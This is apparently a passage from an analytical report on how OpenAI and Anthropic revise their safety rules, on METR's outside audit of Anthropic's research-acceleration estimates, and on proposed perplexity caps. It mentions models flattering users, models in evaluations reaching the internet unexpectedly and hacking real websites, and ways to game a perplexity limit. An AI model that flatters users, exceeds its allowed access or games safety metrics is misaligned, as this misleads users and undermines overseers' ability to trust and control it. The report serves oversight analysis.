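The revised launch rule may matter more than any single test, because it lets OpenAI act on a fault it can't yet measure. However, the company did not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly. Its managers could also have held back the April update under the old rule, but they chose not to.

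There is some later evidence that OpenAI added checks, but much less that they solved the problem. Guo and Wolfe's tests of compliance with the Model Spec are the kind of check that the company had promised, and GPT-5 Thinking did better on them than GPT-4o. But the overall score is a poor measure of flattery because it also covers many other rules. Concern about the behaviour also outlasted the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the April incident, but it was prompted by a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

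A more direct test would be to count sycophantic answers in each new model, using prompts that OpenAI's engineers had not seen. It would also help to know how often testers' doubts have stopped a launch since May 2025. If they never have, the new rule may have made no difference. The rule is still under pressure, because users in Naveed and Fain's experiment gave worse ratings to the version of a model that put accuracy first.

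### Revising the written goals

OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed their stated goals. Their safety policies set out which dangerous abilities a model might develop and what the company will do if that happens. The reason for revising these goals matters as much as whether the revision makes them stricter or looser.

| Change | Trigger | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety policy, April 2025: it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Competition | Looser, under certain conditions |
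| Model Spec, October 2025: more guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance | Incidents | Tighter |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026: a long document that explains its reasoning replaced a list of principles | The company's own review | Neither clearly tighter nor looser |
| Anthropic's safety policy, 2026: a narrower threshold for biological weapons | Unclear | Looser in scope |
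| Anthropic's rules on using its own models, November 2026: a 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Concern about rapid progress | Tighter |

The October 2025 change to the Model Spec is the easiest to interpret. People had reported that chatbots were encouraging their delusions, and OpenAI wrote more specific rules about how its models should respond. The reports came from outside both the specification and the model, and they suggested that the old text had left something out. In April, by contrast, the text had been adequate but the training had not followed it.

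The competition clause in OpenAI's safety policy is harder to judge. A reasonable argument for it is that strict safeguards at one company may achieve little if a rival has already released an equally dangerous system without them. OpenAI also set conditions, such as publicly acknowledging the change. But a competitor's carelessness is not evidence that a safeguard was unnecessary. If every company had such a clause, each could relax its safeguards because another had, and standards could fall across the whole industry, as in the earlier calculation. The clause does at least state in advance when the company might lower its standard, which makes the change easier for outsiders to notice.

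Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds in the company's safety policy for the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording on AI research harder to follow but acceptable. The threshold for biological weapons now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz thought this was a sensible main scenario but worried that the company would overlook other routes to a weapon.

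Mowshowitz also expects companies to change or ignore a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the threshold. He thinks their release decisions have seemed good so far. But making exceptions for models that seem harmless is a problem, since a company racing to release a model has a strong motive to decide that it is harmless.

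Mowshowitz accepts that a company that could never loosen a rule would be unwise to write a strict one. But the bar for loosening should be much higher than it is now, especially when the company is about to break the rule. To check for goal erosion, managers could ask whether they would have changed the threshold if no model had been close to it. They could also apply the old threshold to any model already in development and use the new one only for later models.

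Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a waiting period on 30 November 2026, citing the danger that AI systems might soon build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. Amodei also delayed the first stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular security incident.

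It is too early to know what the 14 days will achieve. They give staff time to examine a new model before it influences its successors, which should help with faults that appear quickly, but some of Anthropic's faults have taken much longer to find. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers on the company's own report, mentions a gap in a safety classifier (a program that screens for dangerous content) that went unnoticed for eleven months.

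### An outside check on Anthropic

Anthropic criticised itself a good deal in the August report. It raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither above "low", and made one of these changes after the classifier gap was discovered. It kept its rating for automated AI research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models now scored so high on the best tests that the tests could no longer measure much improvement. The report also included Claude's review of the risk assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that developers who know what they will measure may end up managing the measurement.

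Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to conduct a large review of past evaluations.

Anthropic has also let outsiders examine its reasoning. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support it (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered almost uninformative about the overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

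For the August report, Anthropic gave METR much more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangement. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

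One question was whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which treats a dramatic acceleration of AI research as an early warning. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

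The public statement was therefore technically defensible, but it gave readers the wrong impression. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A threshold encourages this kind of wording because a result just below it has the same official consequence as one far below it.

METR's main estimate, based on a combined test score, was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests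 than its competitors' models are.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

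On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows either basis, but Anthropic's choice means the filing does not show whether METR changed the company's mind.

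METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a real danger when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something, and whether its conclusions depended on it, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself considered open to several interpretations.

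This was a much stronger check than an internal audit because METR's team did not work for Anthropic, had access to its data and was allowed to publish a conclusion that embarrassed it. But METR had no authority to change anything, and it mainly compared Anthropic's progress with a threshold that Anthropic had written. The check was therefore better suited to finding that Anthropic had misjudged where it stood relative to the threshold than that the threshold was in the wrong place.

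### A yardstick disputed before anyone adopted it

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity. He proposed that they agree on limits based partly on this measure, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called more generally for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they wanted developers to put safeguards in place before each step up.

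Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the words (or parts of words) that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives every correct word a probability of one in four, and a better model that gives every correct word one in two has a perplexity of 2. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first and longest-established stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss.

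The measure is attractive because it gives a definite number and stays useful after models reach full marks on a test. It can also show that progress has sped up, which a company worried about the pace of progress would want to know. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on a set of its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

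Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could game it easily, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and does not affect the score.

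OpenAI's own models show that ability can improve with little change in perplexity. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but on an index that combines many tests of ability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. The best models' scores have been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point difference represents about 16 months of progress. A limit on perplexity would have registered almost none of that progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart but had similar perplexity.

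Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a cap could slow progress, using 19 models that anyone can download. After accounting for perplexity, scores on the same index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models of this kind. The ratio is

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

so a cap could at most halve the pace. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models, or to a world in which perplexity was capped and developers put all their effort into the other stages of training.

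A company could game a limit on perplexity without much ingenuity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary English text would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Nobody expects a company to do exactly this, and inspectors would notice, but there may be subtler ways to make a model score worse than its capabilities warrant.

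For faulty goals, the main drawback of a limit that covered only pretraining is that it could lead companies to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, where a bad reward does the most damage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text, whereas reinforcement learning requires developers to decide what to reward. OpenAI added the thumbs-up ratings at this second stage. The problem resembles that of the recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where improving the attributes in the proxy worsened those left out.

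The two sides disagreed less than the objections suggest. Pachocki had proposed perplexity "and other measurements". He had already acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, is a poor guide to specific dangers, does not measure progress after pretraining and has an unknown minimum. Larsen and colleagues concluded that a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other proposals, and could be part of a larger scheme. They also thought it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it involves a definite number.

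Critics found most of these faults within two weeks, before any company had adopted the limit. They could do this because they were able to compare past models' results with a separate index. But those results can't show how developers would behave under a limit, since developers had no reason to keep perplexity high when they built those models.

Companies that adopt a limit could decide in advance what would count as failure. On Ivanov's figures, models held at a fixed perplexity should gain about 7 points a year on the index. If they gained 13, the limit would not be slowing progress, even if every company complied. Someone would also have to define the milestone in monitoring before the first model reached the limit. Altman expects the limits to rise as safety measures improve. If companies could decide at that point what counted as an improvement, they could raise the limit whenever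 they had a model ready to cross it.
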